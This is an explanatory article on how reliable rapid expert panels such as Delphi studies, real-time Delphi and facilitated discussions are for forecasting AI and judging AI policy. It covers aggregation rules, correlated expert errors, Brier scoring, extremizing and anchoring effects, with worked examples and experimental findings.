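# How reliable is rapid expert consensus for forecasting AI and judging AI policy?

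## What is rapid expert consensus, and what would make it reliable?

Rapid expert consensus is a collective answer that an organiser gets from a group of specialists within minutes to a few weeks. It comes from a rapid panel, in which the organiser chooses the experts, asks them all the same questions and combines their replies into one figure or ranking. Governments, research funders and journalists use these panels on artificial intelligence (AI) when they have to act before firmer evidence exists. They may want the probability that AI systems will do most office work by a certain year, or an estimate of how a licensing law would change the number of serious accidents. Elicitation is the procedure for getting a judgement from each expert, including the wording of the question and the format of the answer. Aggregation is the rule for combining many answers into one.

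Questions of this kind fall under what Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, called "opinion", meaning claims with some evidence behind them but too little to count as knowledge. Dalkey worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that has shaped most of this field. He argued cautiously for asking several people. A group holds at least as much relevant information as any one of its members, but also at least as much misinformation, and a bad procedure may well pool the misinformation. Much therefore depends on how the organiser runs the panel.

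### Three forms of rapid panel

In a single-round panel poll, every expert answers the same questionnaire alone, without seeing anyone else's answers before the poll closes or revising their own. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new forecasting questions to specialists at regular intervals. Most of the time is spent waiting for replies. In *The Delphi Method*, a handbook chapter by a long-time practitioner, Gordon (2009) estimates that one round of questionnaires can take three weeks and that 40 to 75 per cent of participants will respond. Most of the panels he describes have 15 to 35 members, so a panel of 15 could produce only six answers.

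The result is usually a median (the middle answer) with a measure of spread, often the range that holds the middle half of the answers. Gordon prefers the median to the mean because one extreme reply can shift the mean a lot. Suppose five experts expect some AI milestone in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032 and 2100. The median is 2030, but the mean is about 2044, which is later than four of the five experts expect.

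A real-time Delphi lets experts see one another's anonymous answers while the exercise is still running. It is based on the Delphi method, which uses repeated anonymous questionnaires. After each round, the organisers summarise the answers and the reasons behind the extreme ones, and the experts may then revise their answers. Gordon estimates that three rounds take three to four months. *RT Delphi* (Gordon and Pease, 2006) removed the rounds. An expert enters an estimate and a reason on a web page, which shows the group's current average or median and the other experts' reasons. The expert can change the answer immediately or return a day later, when the group figure may have changed. The result is the median or average when the organiser closes the page.

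Organisers can also show experts the spread of the group's answers. In a sample display that Gordon reproduces, 60 answers average about 47 but range from 10 to 100, with 13 between 64 and 82. An expert who saw only the average would not know how divided the group was.

In a real-time Delphi, the group results an expert sees depend on when they join. Steiner (2026), in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, makes this point about Durvey, a current online tool he helped create. An expert may see a summary of three or four answers if they join early, or thirty if they join late. Durvey's users can reduce this difference by hiding the group results until a set number of experts have answered, or by allowing no revisions until everyone has replied, which in effect brings back separate rounds. These settings matter because experts may shift their answers towards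 a number already on the screen, an effect that experimenters have measured.

In a live facilitated discussion, experts meet in person or on a call and hear one another's reasons. Dalkey's team at RAND used a strict version in 1968 with two groups of five graduate students. Each group chose a discussion leader at random, listed everything relevant its members knew, and worked out an estimate in several ways. The members then judged which approach was most solid and tried to agree on one number. They succeeded on all but one of the twenty questions. Five questions took about two and a half hours, or half an hour each. Looser meetings can be faster. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook, says a group meeting may reach its final forecasts in minutes.

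A group can produce an estimate without everyone agreeing to it aloud. Gordon describes a voting machine, the PC Voter, that gave each person a small terminal with one knob for their estimate and another for their confidence in it. The software gave less weight to low-confidence answers and charted the distribution on a screen. Votes stayed private, at least until someone spoke up to defend one. Gordon recommends the machine for topics that are both urgent and sensitive, and gives the example of discussing executive pay in front of the executives.

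### From RAND's questionnaires to online panels

All three forms derive partly from a 1951 RAND study. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360, so the highest answer was about twice the lowest instead of a hundred times. Nobody has been able to check whether the true figure was near that range. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wrote that the Delphi method's purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. The method became famous through a long-range forecast that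 Gordon and Helmer published in 1964, whose 82 panellists included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Researchers have since run thousands of Delphi studies.

The wish to avoid postal delays is nearly as old. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that within a few years each expert would sit at a console while a computer worked out the group's response and sent it back. Murray Turoff did something close to that in the spring of 1970, when he ran an anonymous computer conference described in *Delphi Conferencing* (Turoff, 1972). Twenty people around the United States logged in whenever it suited them, added proposals and comments, and voted on them while the computer kept a running tally. Feedback was immediate, but the conference lasted thirteen weeks, so a "real-time" method is not necessarily quick. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) already used the term "real-time Delphi"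 and noted as a drawback that the designers of a computer version must settle its rules before it starts, whereas a human team can adjust a paper questionnaire between rounds.

The web made the format easy to run. *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study* (Gordon, 2007) describes an early test that gathered expert views for a set of global energy scenarios and yielded information about as rich as the slower method would have produced. Rich information is a reasonable goal for a scenario exercise, but a panel can give many interesting reasons for a forecast and still get the date wrong.

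### Why speed appeals in AI

A slow study of AI may describe systems that newer ones have already replaced. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, illustrates the pace of change with a large survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey held one year before. The newer survey ran in 2023 and appeared in a journal in October 2025, although a preprint had circulated well before then. In early 2026 it was still the most recent survey of its size. The tests that developers use to measure AI ability also become outdated quickly. According to the review, the leading tests often stop distinguishing between the best systems within two years of release.

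Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. They want frequent monitoring of many indicators, including the judgement of AI researchers. Rapid panels are one way to get fresh information, but the need for it does not establish that quick answers are good. Both a supporter and a critic of the Delphi method described its reliance on quick judgements. Dalkey, who favoured the method, called it an efficient way to "cream the tops of the heads" of knowledgeable people. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a hostile review that RAND itself published, listed the acceptance of "snap judgments on complex issues" among its faults.

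Collecting forecasts quickly also doesn't let anyone score them sooner, because the outcome of a forecast about 2030 won't be known until then.

### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

Agreement is how close the panel members' answers are to one another. An organiser can measure it on the day the panel closes, which is probably one reason it gets so much attention. According to OTexts, a Delphi panel has reached satisfactory consensus once its responses vary little enough. In *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) observe that Delphi users treat the resulting consensus as a form of evidence.

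Accuracy is how close the panel's answer is to what happens, so it can usually be measured only years later, if at all. Dalkey tested whether agreement could be used in place of accuracy. He asked students questions whose answers the experimenters could look up, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Across the questions, the spread of a group's answers had a correlation of 0.26 with the error of its median, so spread accounted for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in error. Dalkey judged the correlation "not high enough to be interesting". But when he plotted the average error at each level of spread, the error rose steadily as the spread grew.

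The two results are compatible. Groups that agreed closely tended to be nearer the truth over many questions, but close agreement was very weak evidence of accuracy on any single question, and a minister who convenes a panel generally has only one. There is some doubt about how well results from undergraduates answering almanac questions apply to specialists forecasting AI. Dalkey thought that forecasting behaved much the same way but wanted more controlled tests before relying on that similarity.

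Dalkey also used the word "reliability" in a narrower sense, for the tendency of two equally competent panels to give similar answers. In his data, this tendency rose with group size. It is useful because a result that changes with every new panel can hardly guide anyone, but two panels can still make the same mistake. The finding also assumes that members are picked at random from all the suitable experts, and Dalkey doubted that anyone ever chooses a small advisory group that way.

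For forecasts in the form of probabilities, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Take the probability that the panel gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

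Imagine a panel whose members all give an event a 10% chance. The event happens. The panel's score on that question is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. A second panel is split down the middle, with half its members at 10% and half at 90%, so that its average is 50%. Its score is (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25. The panel in perfect agreement did far worse than the panel in open dispute. (The members of the split panel, scored one by one, average 0.41, so their pooled answer also beat their typical individual answer.)

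Had the event not happened, the unanimous panel would have scored 0.01 and the divided one 0.25 again. Which panel should be expected to score better depends on how likely the event really was. If its true chance is q, a forecast of p has an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is luck that no forecaster can remove, and the first is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. For the unanimous panel, the average score is 0.01 + 0.8q, which is below the divided panel's 0.25 as long as q is under 30%. A unanimous forecast of 10% can therefore be very good or very bad depending on the question, and we can't tell which from the panel's agreement alone.

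A panel is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. Calibration describes a whole record of forecasts, and well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who says 10% on two thirds of the days and 70% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies, is equally well calibrated but has a better score of 0.13. Only the colleague's forecasts help people plan for rain, because they distinguish the days when it is likely from the days when it is not.

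### What evidence of reliability would look like

Gordon recalls a little-known RAND project that combined the predictions of horse-racing handicappers to see whether the composite could beat any single handicapper. Horse races were nearly ideal for testing experts because newspapers printed the predictions beforehand, the result was known within a day and indisputable, and there was always another race. Forecasts about AI seldom have any of these features, so the organiser has to build them in.

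The organiser needs to define the terms of each question before anyone answers. The forecast "AI will transform office work" is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable version would be "By 31 December 2028, a named test will show an AI system completing a certain list of office tasks without help", provided the organiser also writes down who will check and what counts as help. Forecasters call a question "resolved" once its answer is known under such rules. Gordon considered keeping a "batting average" for each expert, but recognised that even in retrospect it is often hard to tell whether a forecast came true.

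Some questions have no outcome that could show whether an answer was right. Gordon separates forecasts of what will occur from judgements of what ought to occur and proposals for bringing it about. A panel on AI policy may face all three in one questionnaire. Researchers can eventually check, at least in principle, whether a reporting rule leads companies to disclose more incidents. But whether the rule is worth its cost to small firms depends partly on values, so a Brier score can't be applied to that judgement. Turoff said that a policy issue has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". That seems too strong for the factual parts of a policy question, but it is a fair warning about the rest. Sackman complained that Delphi studies presented collected opinion as if it were systematic prediction. He held that their accuracy must stay suspect until someone ties the questions to outcomes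 that outsiders can verify.

Judging a panel's calibration also requires enough resolved questions. Suppose a panel says 70% on ten questions whose true chance is only 50%. There is still about a 17% chance that seven or more of the events happen, which would make the panel look well calibrated or even underconfident. With a hundred such questions, the chance of seventy or more is below one in ten thousand. These probabilities hold only if the questions are independent. Questions about AI often are not, because one burst of progress can settle a dozen of them the same way at once. A record of fifty resolved forecasts may then be no more informative than ten independent ones.

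Finally, the panel's score should be compared with that of a baseline forecast, which is the answer a simple rule would give without any experts. The rule might use the share of similar events that happened in the past, or assume that a trend will continue at its present rate. In the rain example, the constant 30% is the baseline, and the skilled forecaster improves on it by lowering the score from 0.21 to 0.13. Without such a comparison, a low score may show only that the questions were easy. For example, a panel that gives a 2% chance to each of fifty far-fetched events will score very well if none of them occurs, but so would answering "no" every time.

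The record on AI is thin by these standards. Sarma and colleagues say the field's main weaknesses include a lack of resolved forecasts and a lack of independent checks on its influential models.

With so few outcomes to go on, people tend to judge a panel by one memorable success or failure, which is too little to show whether its probabilities were well calibrated. Events that a perfectly calibrated panel puts at 10% should still happen one time in ten, and a very overconfident panel can still be right about an event it puts at 90%. Looking back at the 1964 forecast, Gordon credits it with oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated language translation, and counts controlled nuclear fusion and a manned landing on Mars among its big misses. Someone could use that list to praise or criticise the panel, but not to work out its calibration, because the list leaves out how probable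 the panellists thought each event was and by when they expected it.

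## Why can a panel agree and still be wrong?

A panel can agree on a wrong answer because mistakes that all its members make don't show up as differences between their answers. For numerical answers, an exact formula relates the group's error to the members' errors and the spread of their answers.

### The error identity

In the Brier score example, the divided panel's pooled forecast scored 0.25, while its members' own scores averaged 0.41. The difference of 0.16 comes from the spread. Each member, at 10% or 90%, was 0.4 away from the pooled answer of 50%, and 0.4 squared is 0.16. The same relation holds whenever the organiser takes the mean of a set of answers:

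group's squared error = average squared error of the individuals − spread of the answers

Spread here means the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean.

Suppose an AI milestone will arrive in 2030. Two experts forecast 2031 and two forecast 2037, so the mean forecast is 2034, four years late. The experts' errors are 1, 1, 7 and 7 years, and the average of their squares is 25. Each forecast is three years from the mean, so the spread, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 9. The group's squared error is 25 − 9 = 16, which is the square of the mean forecast's four-year error.

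Suppose the organiser now shows the experts the group mean and invites them to reconsider. If all four move to 2034, the spread falls to zero and each expert's squared error becomes 16. The panel looks much more certain, but the group's squared error is still 16. If a persuasive member instead brings everyone to 2035, the average individual error stays at 25 with no spread to subtract, so the group's squared error rises from 16 to 25. Feedback or discussion helps the group only when it reduces the average individual error by more than it reduces the spread, which means moving the group mean closer to the truth.

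Researchers call the formula the diversity prediction theorem. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that more varied answers are more accurate only when the sets being compared have the same average individual error, and that greater variety often raises that error. Some have nonetheless taken the theorem as proof that more varied panels are more accurate. But if a fifth expert joins the panel above and forecasts 2080, the spread rises from 9 to about 346 and the group's error grows from 4 years to 13.

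The formula guarantees only that the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined 8,650 sets of forecasts from a long-running American survey in which professional economists predict indicators such as national output. The mean beat most of the economists in only 67% of cases, and all of them in under 2%. In one case, 85% of the 39 participants did better than the mean because four others were wildly wrong. Averaging was still useful, since nobody knows beforehand which economist will do best. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), which draws on the same survey, found a typical error of about 20% for pooled forecasts, compared with 15% for the winning forecasters and 31% for a standard statistical method.

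### Errors that experts share

Averaging improves a forecast by cancelling errors in opposite directions, such as when one expert's date is three years too early and another's is three years too late. It doesn't remove an error the experts share, so if both dates are three years too early, their mean is also three years too early.

To see how much this matters, let each expert's error have variance s², and let the errors of every pair of experts have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. With n experts there are n individual variances to add up and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rs². Dividing the total by n² gives:

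variance of the mean = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If each expert's error has variance s² and any two experts' errors have correlation r, the error of an n-expert average has variance rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows, so n experts are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones, a number that can't exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, thirty experts reduce the variance to 0.517s², about the same as two independent experts would, and a thousand would still be equivalent to slightly fewer than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found them remarkably tight.

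| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 30 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Experts' forecasts are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their average correlation was 0.60. Correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Broomell and Budescu infer that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. However, the correlation between experts' answers can overstate the correlation between their errors, because two good forecasters' answers will be correlated when both track the truth.

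*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) avoids that problem by looking at where the true value fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty. Across 40 panels that had answered questions with known outcomes, the mean correlation between experts was 0.39. The panels averaged 17 members. The formula applies only roughly to Cooke's measure, but by that formula a 17-member panel with this correlation is worth about 2.3 independent experts. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) also found that correlations between experts were common, and that statistical models that allowed for them produced better forecasts where they existed.

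Broomell and Budescu treat each expert's opinion as a weighted sum of pieces of evidence, plus some random error. In their model, opinions become more alike when experts give the evidence similar weights and especially when the pieces of evidence are strongly related. This is probably a bad sign for AI panels, because AI experts rely on many of the same papers and benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) and follow the same public debate about what the results mean.

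If the answers to a popular benchmark leak into the data used to train new systems, scores rise faster than ability does, and every expert who relies on them forecasts milestones too early. Ten more experts who rely on the same scores will repeat the mistake. Someone who studies how offices use the software may add more to the panel, even if they are a worse forecaster individually. Broomell and Budescu report a similar result from earlier work by Robin Hogarth: a new member who lowers the average correlation between members' judgments can be more valuable than one with a better individual record.

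A bias common to the whole panel needs separate treatment. Correlated errors can change direction from one question to the next, so the same experts may be too early about coding and too late about robots. A common bias pushes every answer the same way on every question. It could arise, for example, if people who expect rapid progress are more likely to choose a career in AI. If the bias is b, the expected squared error of the group is:

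b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With a bias of 4 years, an s of 6 years and a correlation of 0.5, one expert has an expected squared error of 52. A panel of thirty lowers it to 34.6, and an unlimited panel to 34. Recruiting people with different sources of information lowers the correlation, and if it fell to zero, a very large panel could reduce the error to about 16. That remainder is the bias squared, which no panel size removes. To correct for it, the organiser would have to estimate the bias from past forecasts and subtract it from the panel's forecast, which requires many resolved questions.

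Bias and correlated errors are hard to tell apart even with plenty of data. Reia and Fontanari compared the economists with simulated forecasters whose answers had the same spread but were centered on the truth. In 85% of cases, the real group's error was too large to be plausibly explained by such scatter, so they concluded that the economists were biased. But the simulated forecasters were also independent, so correlated errors could have produced the same result.

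### One set of answers, three averages

The choice of average can greatly change a panel's headline figure. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a serious AI accident within ten years as 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 19.4%, and the median is 10%.

A third option is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The five answers become odds of about 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.135, which converts back to a probability of 0.135/1.135, or about 11.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so this method is also called logarithmic pooling.

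Each rule responds differently when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 19.4% | 10% | 11.9% |
| The highest answer becomes 90% | 25.4% | 10% | 16.2% |
| The lowest answer becomes 0.1% | 19.0% | 10% | 6.9% |

The mean barely changes if the most sceptical expert says 0.1% instead of 2%, although 0.1% is twenty times smaller. The geometric mean of odds changes much more, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. Neither change affects the median. This protects it from careless or strategic answers, and taking medians worked well in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. But the median also discards information, since it would still be 10% if the two highest answers both rose to 95%.

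An organiser who picks the averaging rule after seeing the answers can therefore report either "10%" or "nearly 20%" without misstating anything. Fixing the rule beforehand and publishing all the answers is safer. But no rule can correct for an error the experts share. If all five experts' estimates are too low for the same reason, all three averages will be too low.

### Extremizing

The average of experts' forecasts can be too cautious when the experts have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one flip land heads should give a 2/3 chance of heads next time. If two experts watched the same flip, both say 2/3 and their average is correct. If they watched different flips and both saw heads, each still says 2/3, but the right forecast from two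 heads is 3/4.

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from 50% to make up for this. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one. For the coin, the odds have to go from 2 to 3, which takes a power of about 1.6. For the five experts on AI accidents, a power of 1.5 turns 11.9% into 4.7%.

The adjustment assumes that the experts hold different evidence. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that it can move the average in the wrong direction when some of the evidence overlaps. Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, each after seeing two past loans and with no other information. One saw two defaults and says 75%. The other saw one default and one repayment and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted and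 the best estimate is 66.7%, so the average should be raised. If they both saw the same loan default, the evidence is only two defaults in three loans and the best estimate is 60%, so the average is already too high.

Extremizing has improved pooled forecasts, but some groups need less of it. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that teams of superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, often needed little or none. Their forecasts had already converged, probably close to the best that the available information allowed. AI experts may also need little, but only because they have read the same things.

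Pushing a forecast away from 50% is harder to justify for rare events, because it makes sense if the experts started at 50% before looking at the evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue for pushing away from the base rate instead, which is how often such events usually happen. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. Suppose the five experts on AI accidents began with a base rate of 2%, and separate evidence led them up to a pooled 11.9%. The same push away from 2% raises the forecast to about 26%, whereas pushing away from 50% lowers it to 4.7%. Experts may not agree on a base rate for an event with no precedent, and then the organiser cannot know whether to push the forecast up or down.

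### Weighting experts by past performance

Cooke's method gives more influence to experts who have done well on test questions. Each expert gives three values for every unknown quantity: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The experts do this for the quantities of interest and for about 14 test questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Over twenty test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the middle estimate, nine between the middle estimate and the high value, and one above the high value. An expert who has eight fall outside the range was badly overconfident and gets less weight.

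The results depend heavily on what the organiser combines. Cooke measures error as a multiple of the true value, so an error of 2 means that the forecast missed by twice the true value. In an earlier comparison of 49 panels, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a mean error of 1,472, though a few enormous misses can produce a mean that large. Pooling the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights, then taking the median of the result, reduced the error to 3.8. Weighting the experts by performance reduced it further to 2.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them properly.

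Performance weighting assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the real ones. Cooke reports that experts' performance persists and that weighting also improves forecasts on questions that weren't used to set the weights. The assumption is much harder to defend for distant forecasts about AI. An organiser could test experts on next quarter's benchmark scores, but doing well on those may be weak evidence that someone can predict the effects of a licensing law in 2035.

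With few test questions, a good record may be mostly luck. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* suggests one explanation for why simple averages often hold up well against more elaborate methods, which is that estimating each expert's skill and the correlations between experts adds errors of its own. Even weighting the experts accurately can't remove a mistake they all make, since it only shifts influence from one person who makes it to another.

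### Does agreement carry any information?

Agreement is still some clue to accuracy, as the weak correlation between the two in Dalkey's RAND experiments suggests. He ran them in 1968 with groups of 11 to 30 paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. In a typical session, the students answered twenty questions from memory over two or more Delphi rounds. Their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured error by the ratio between the group's median and the true answer.

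For a given spread of answers, the average error was consistently larger than it would have been if the students' answers had been scattered at random around the right one. Dalkey took the excess as a sign of bias. Even a group whose answers were close together therefore tended to be further from the truth than the spread implied.

After the students in Dalkey's experiment saw the group's answers, the spread of their own answers became a worse guide to the error. The median improved on 89 questions in the second round, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80. But the spread shrank by more than the error did, and the same amount of agreement went with a larger error in the second round than in the first. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. An organiser who wants to use agreement as evidence should record it before the experts see one another's answers.

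The students also rated their own competence or confidence, generally from 1 to 5. Those who rated themselves highly were no more accurate than the whole group, so the ratings didn't help identify whom to listen to. But the group's average rating did help show which answers to trust. On questions where that average was 3 or more, the groups with the narrowest spread of answers were off by about 15% on average, and those with the widest by a factor of nearly five. Where it was between 2.5 and 3, even the narrowest groups were off by a factor of about 1.9. Some of these error figures are based on few questions, but agreement seems to have been a better sign of accuracy when the students also rated themselves higher.

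Dalkey also tested the effect of speed, allowing between 15 seconds and four minutes per question. Errors were lowest at about 30 seconds, higher at one or two minutes, and higher still at 15 seconds, which was barely enough time to read the question and write a number. This is limited support for rapid panels, because the students could not look anything up and could only think longer about what they already knew. An AI expert with an extra day could read a new paper or check an old trend. Dalkey warned that the result did not give the best time for harder estimates, such as the date of a new technology.

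Professional economists show a similar weak link between agreement and accuracy, and it weakens the further ahead they forecast. For forecasts of American national output from 1968 to 2019, Reia and Fontanari found that the correlation between the spread of forecasts and the group's error was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. Among their simulated unbiased forecasters, the correlation stayed at around 0.4 however far ahead the forecast was. One likely reason for the difference is that unexpected events over a year make all the economists' forecasts wrong together, which adds to the group's error but not to its spread. Panels on AI often forecast even further ahead, by five or ten years.

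Among the 40 panels that Cooke studied, agreement did not predict performance. He also found that experts whose ranges caught or missed the truth on the same questions as their colleagues' were better calibrated in panels that were well calibrated overall, but worse calibrated in panels that were not. An organiser would therefore have to know how good a panel is before learning anything from its agreement.

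The link Dalkey found between agreement and accuracy probably depends on how much a group knows. Students who know roughly how many people live in Africa, and how common telephones were there, will give answers that are closer together and closer to the truth. But experts can also agree because they all extend the same trend line, in which case their agreement reflects a shared assumption.

Suppose thirty experts forecast when an AI milestone will be reached, and their answers scatter by about five years around the panel's mean. If their errors are independent, the mean will typically miss by about 0.9 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, most of each expert's error is common to everyone, and the mean will typically miss by about ten years. The scatter is the same in both cases, so the answers alone can't show which one applies.

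For almanac questions, researchers can learn how much error usually goes with a given spread, but the relation may not hold for other subjects. Dalkey found much less error for the same spread in a small set of short-range economic forecasts from another study than among his students, although there were too few cases to be sure. For a kind of event that has never happened, there are no past cases from which to estimate the relation. Every expert may also lack evidence about what will decide the date. If progress depends on a training method that no one has invented yet, thirty experts can extend today's trend to 2032 and agree closely, but their spread will not reflect the invention that could bring the date forward or the obstacle that could delay it.

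## Are experts pulled towards the numbers they are shown?

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to give an answer closer to that number, which psychologists call anchoring. In a rapid panel, anchoring can make the answers agree more closely without bringing their average nearer to the truth. It can also push the average further from the truth.

### Where the numbers come from

Suppose five experts estimate how many months it will take an AI system to pass a certain test. Their private estimates are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which average 60. To show the format, the organiser has printed "e.g. 20 months" beside the answer box. If each expert settles halfway between the example and their own estimate, the answers become 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The average falls to 40, and the range shrinks from 80 months to 40. A larger panel wouldn't help, because the example would pull the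 added experts' answers towards 20 too.

In a real-time Delphi, the second expert to log in may see only one colleague's answer. Later experts see a running mean or median that includes answers from people who saw earlier figures, so any pull from the first answers also affects the figures shown to later experts.

An expert who returns to revise an estimate may also see their own earlier answer. Seeing it makes them more likely to keep that answer, which counteracts the pull of the group figure.

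Moving towards a colleague's estimate can be reasonable, because it may contain a good deal of information about AI, whereas the organiser's example contains none. Becker's doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), distinguishes people who change their answer because they think others may know better from people who only want to fit in. It cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed much less when they exchanged answers anonymously than when they could see each other. But *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a laboratory test of a Delphi variant, reports that influence was still substantial among anonymous participants, even on purely logical questions.

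### How the order of answers changes the result

Now suppose the organiser removes the example and displays the running mean instead. The experts answer one at a time, starting with the one whose private estimate is lowest, and each gives equal weight to the displayed mean and their own estimate.

| Private estimate | Mean on display | Answer entered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 |
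| 60 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 80 | 30.8 | 55.4 |
| 100 | 37.0 | 68.5 |

The final mean is about 43 months, or about 77 if the same experts answer in the opposite order. In both cases, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from 28 months to 17. The display therefore makes the panel look more united, and the panel's forecast depends on who answered first. The order would still matter with a running median, since the final median would be 42.5 months in one order and 77.5 in the other.

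The first expert has so much influence because every later answer includes part of theirs. In this example, the first expert's private estimate has 49% of the weight in the final mean, and the last expert's has 10%. With thirty experts, the first would still have about 21%, compared with 3% in an ordinary average.

Real experts are unlikely to arrive in perfect order, but their order may not be random either. For example, people who expect rapid progress might be keener to answer a survey about it. A random order would remove the bias only on average. Across all 120 possible orders of these five experts, the final means average 60 months, but a single panel would typically end about ten months above or below that.

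### What happened when experimenters displayed the group's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students at ETH Zurich in twelve groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders were registered in 2006. They estimated each answer five times. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' estimates, on two they saw the group's mean after each round, and on two they saw everyone's individual estimates. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing.

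Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread but hardly changed the group's error. The true answer also tended to lie closer to the edge of the group's range. An observer who sorted the twelve estimates and worked outwards from the middle had to include about one more on each side to reach the truth than in groups without feedback. Yet the students who saw others' estimates became more confident in their own. A government that consulted such a group would find its members in close agreement and confident, but no more accurate.

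The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the mean, but this was partly luck in the choice of questions. Switzerland's population density was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre. The median first estimate was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. Most students had guessed too low, so seeing a mean that was far too high moved their estimates in the right direction.

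Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, questioned the conclusion that seeing others' answers did not help. They suspected that the Zurich students needed to hear reasons as well as numbers, or that people would cooperate better if paid for the group's accuracy. They asked University of Pennsylvania undergraduates sixteen factual questions, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In one condition, students worked alone and answered every question twice. In the other two, students made a private estimate, spent 90 seconds in a text chat in groups of eight to ten, then made a second private estimate. The chat page listed everyone's first estimate and confidence. Students in one chat condition earned money for their own accuracy, and those in the other for the accuracy of their group's median.

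Second estimates were significantly better on twelve of the sixteen questions in both chat conditions, and on none among students working alone. For the height of the world's tallest building, which was 2,723 feet, the typical error fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 in chat groups with individual pay, but only from 1,770 to 1,673 among students working alone. Group pay made no consistent difference. Confidence rose less reliably than in Zurich, increasing on half the questions under individual pay and on only two under group pay.

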